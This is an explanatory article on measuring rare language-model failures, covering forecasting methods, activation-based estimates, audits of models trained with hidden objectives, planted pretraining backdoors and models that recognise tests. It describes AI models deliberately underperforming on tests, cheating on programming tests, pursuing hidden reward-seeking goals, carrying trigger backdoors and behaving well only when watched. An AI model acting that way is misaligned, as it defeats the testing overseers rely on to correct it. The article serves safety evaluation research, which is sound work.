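A developer who has tested 1,000 queries may want to know what the worst of 100,000 will do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, noticed that a test contains more information than whether the model failed. Each query has what they call an elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and this can be above zero even if every answer so far has been safe. Their forecast works as follows:

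1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Keep the ten highest and convert each to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a query is (one in 100, one in 1,000 and so on).
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

On this line, the exponent of p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. None of the first 1,000 queries would be likely to produce a failure in a single attempt, but the riskiest in 100,000 would produce one in a tenth of its answers.

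Extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, gives reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but only far enough into the tail, and a test set may not reach that far. Because the line depends on ten queries, it can also vary considerably between test sets.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They mostly forecast the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical method. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

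Another test, smaller and more realistic, counted any answer containing a key piece of information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would produce such an answer more than half the time. Forecasts for fixed sentences were too low in 34% of cases, which is dangerous because low forecasts make a model look safer than it is.

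A deployment can be risky even when the risk from each query is low. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the tests, but people who want to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails. The experiments also extended the line by at most a factor of 1,000, and a forecast for a popular chatbot would have to extend it much further.

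Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their risk estimates and also reported accurate results. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random into test and deployment sets, so most of the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the test set, which made the test easier than one on a new subject would be.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

Sampling and searching both depend on finding at least one failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether the probability of a failure could be estimated from a model's activations even if nobody has seen one. Their example is a hash function, a program that scrambles its input into a code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the function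 spreads its outputs almost evenly.

One method for estimating how often a language model fails splits the activations just before the output into two parts. Suppose a failure requires an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs in one run in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, a researcher would see each value six or seven times but almost certainly never both in the same run. If the parts are independent, the researcher can multiply the two rates to estimate a failure rate of one in 100 million. In effect, the method combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run, so 65,536 runs provide more than 4 billion combinations.

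Wu and Hilton tested this on three tiny transformers, the largest with four layers. A "failure" meant that the model's top prediction on a random string of tokens was a chosen token, an event with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model about 4 billion times on each type of input. On the largest model, the activation method's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 9, compared with 14 for guessing the same number for every token and about 5 for the better of two methods that searched for inputs producing the token. The researchers attribute much of the activation method's error to the fact that two parts of a real network's activations aren't independent. They also corrected every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known answers.

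Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody has those answers in practice. On the same benchmark without the correction, the search methods often found nothing and estimated zero for the rarest tokens. The activation method's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu propose a different method that reaches a rare event in stages, just as a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each stage. This method was less biased than the older activation method but more erratic from token to token. Which one scored better depended on how heavily low estimates were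 penalized. When the penalty was large, the older method scored better because it tended to overestimate, which may be what a safety auditor wants.

The new method assumes a simplified distribution of activations, and it badly underestimated some probabilities where that assumption was wrong. Both studies also cover only single tokens and random input. The failures people worry about usually involve long answers to meaningful requests, and nobody has shown comparable estimates for those.

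### Audits with a known answer

None of these methods helps someone who doesn't know which failure to estimate. To test how well people can find an unknown failure, researchers hide a behaviour in a model and ask others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it predicted the systems scoring its answers would reward. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data identified the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

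One team's failure is weak evidence about how much access matters. But in another exercise that year, access to prompts and answers alone was again not enough, this time to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, act as the auditor. They hid 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained in each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from confessing. These combinations gave 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and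 made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, such as writing the first words of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automatic auditor | 30.9% |
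| Activations pushed in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

Extra information could make the auditor worse. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. The auditor also overlooked useful evidence. In one case, a model cheated on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder revealed features in it for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

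The auditor's best tools needed only prompts and answers. The human teams who succeeded also had the training data, which this auditor lacked, so these results don't necessarily contradict the teams' experience. Some of the prompting tools also go beyond ordinary chat by having the model continue raw text or write the user's next message, which many commercial services don't allow.

Success depended even more on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that picked up an unwanted behaviour from the web. The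 behaviours tested here came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than pretraining does.

Repeating an audit helps less than one would expect from the average success rate. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, ten runs would find the behaviour 99% of the time. But the plain auditor found one behaviour, excessive concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs and hardly ever found some others. More runs with the same tools would mostly have found the easy behaviours again. The auditor also knew that each model was hiding something. A real auditor who finds nothing has to decide whether to stop, and ten runs could leave up to ten different guesses to check, with no way to look up which were right.

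### Planted documents and undetectable backdoors

Testing is hardest when somebody has hidden a behaviour on purpose. A backdoor is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted documents in the pretraining data of models with up to 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor, and larger models did not need many more, even though they were trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models write gibberish. The experiment doesn't show that a more complicated behaviour would be as easy to install or would survive extensive post-training.

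Someone who read a random sample of the data would almost certainly miss 250 planted documents among billions. Random testing would almost certainly miss the failure too if the trigger were a phrase that ordinary users never write. The rule of three would still hold for ordinary use, where the failure rate would be close to zero. But the average rate is the wrong thing to measure, because someone who knows the trigger can produce the failure whenever they like.

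In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in a model that no test of the model's outputs can detect in a practical amount of time. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, an assumption that secure websites also rely on. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of network, even someone who reads all the weights can't detect the backdoor, though this requires a further assumption about a hard mathematical problem.

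The proof applies to developers who build a backdoor deliberately and fully control training. It doesn't imply that planted web pages could produce an undetectable backdoor, or that one could arise by accident. Researchers can detect many cruder backdoors. But a customer who receives a finished model from a developer they don't trust can't rule out a backdoor by testing alone, and would need evidence about how the developer trained it.

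### Models that recognise a test

A backdoor's trigger could also be a sign that the model is in real use. Wu and Hilton describe how a model could look for clues about whether it is still in training and behave well only if it is. If such a model could tell tests from real use perfectly, 10,000 tests without a failure would bound its failure rate at 0.03% only in tests, and its failure rate in real use could be anything. Even a model that isn't deceptive could recognise a test, because its training data may have included the questions of a public benchmark.

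Two of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* depended on context in a similar way. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had the model write many messages as if it were the user, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The trigger appeared in the invented messages because the model had learned what kind of conversation the behaviour belonged to. A vaguer trigger might not appear this way.

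Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a range of inputs so broad that anything the model could encounter in use has at least a tiny probability of appearing. Researchers would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action over the whole range, without guessing which clue would trigger one. This would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could not satisfy it by accident. It would also require far more accurate estimates, because current ones are often off by a factor of five or more for a single token in a four-layer model.

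Real use avoids part of this problem because its queries are the ones that matter. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries a model receives after release, and updating the forecast as it rises. A developer could then see a risk growing and withdraw or repair the model before the first serious failure, provided it had thought to measure that kind of failure.
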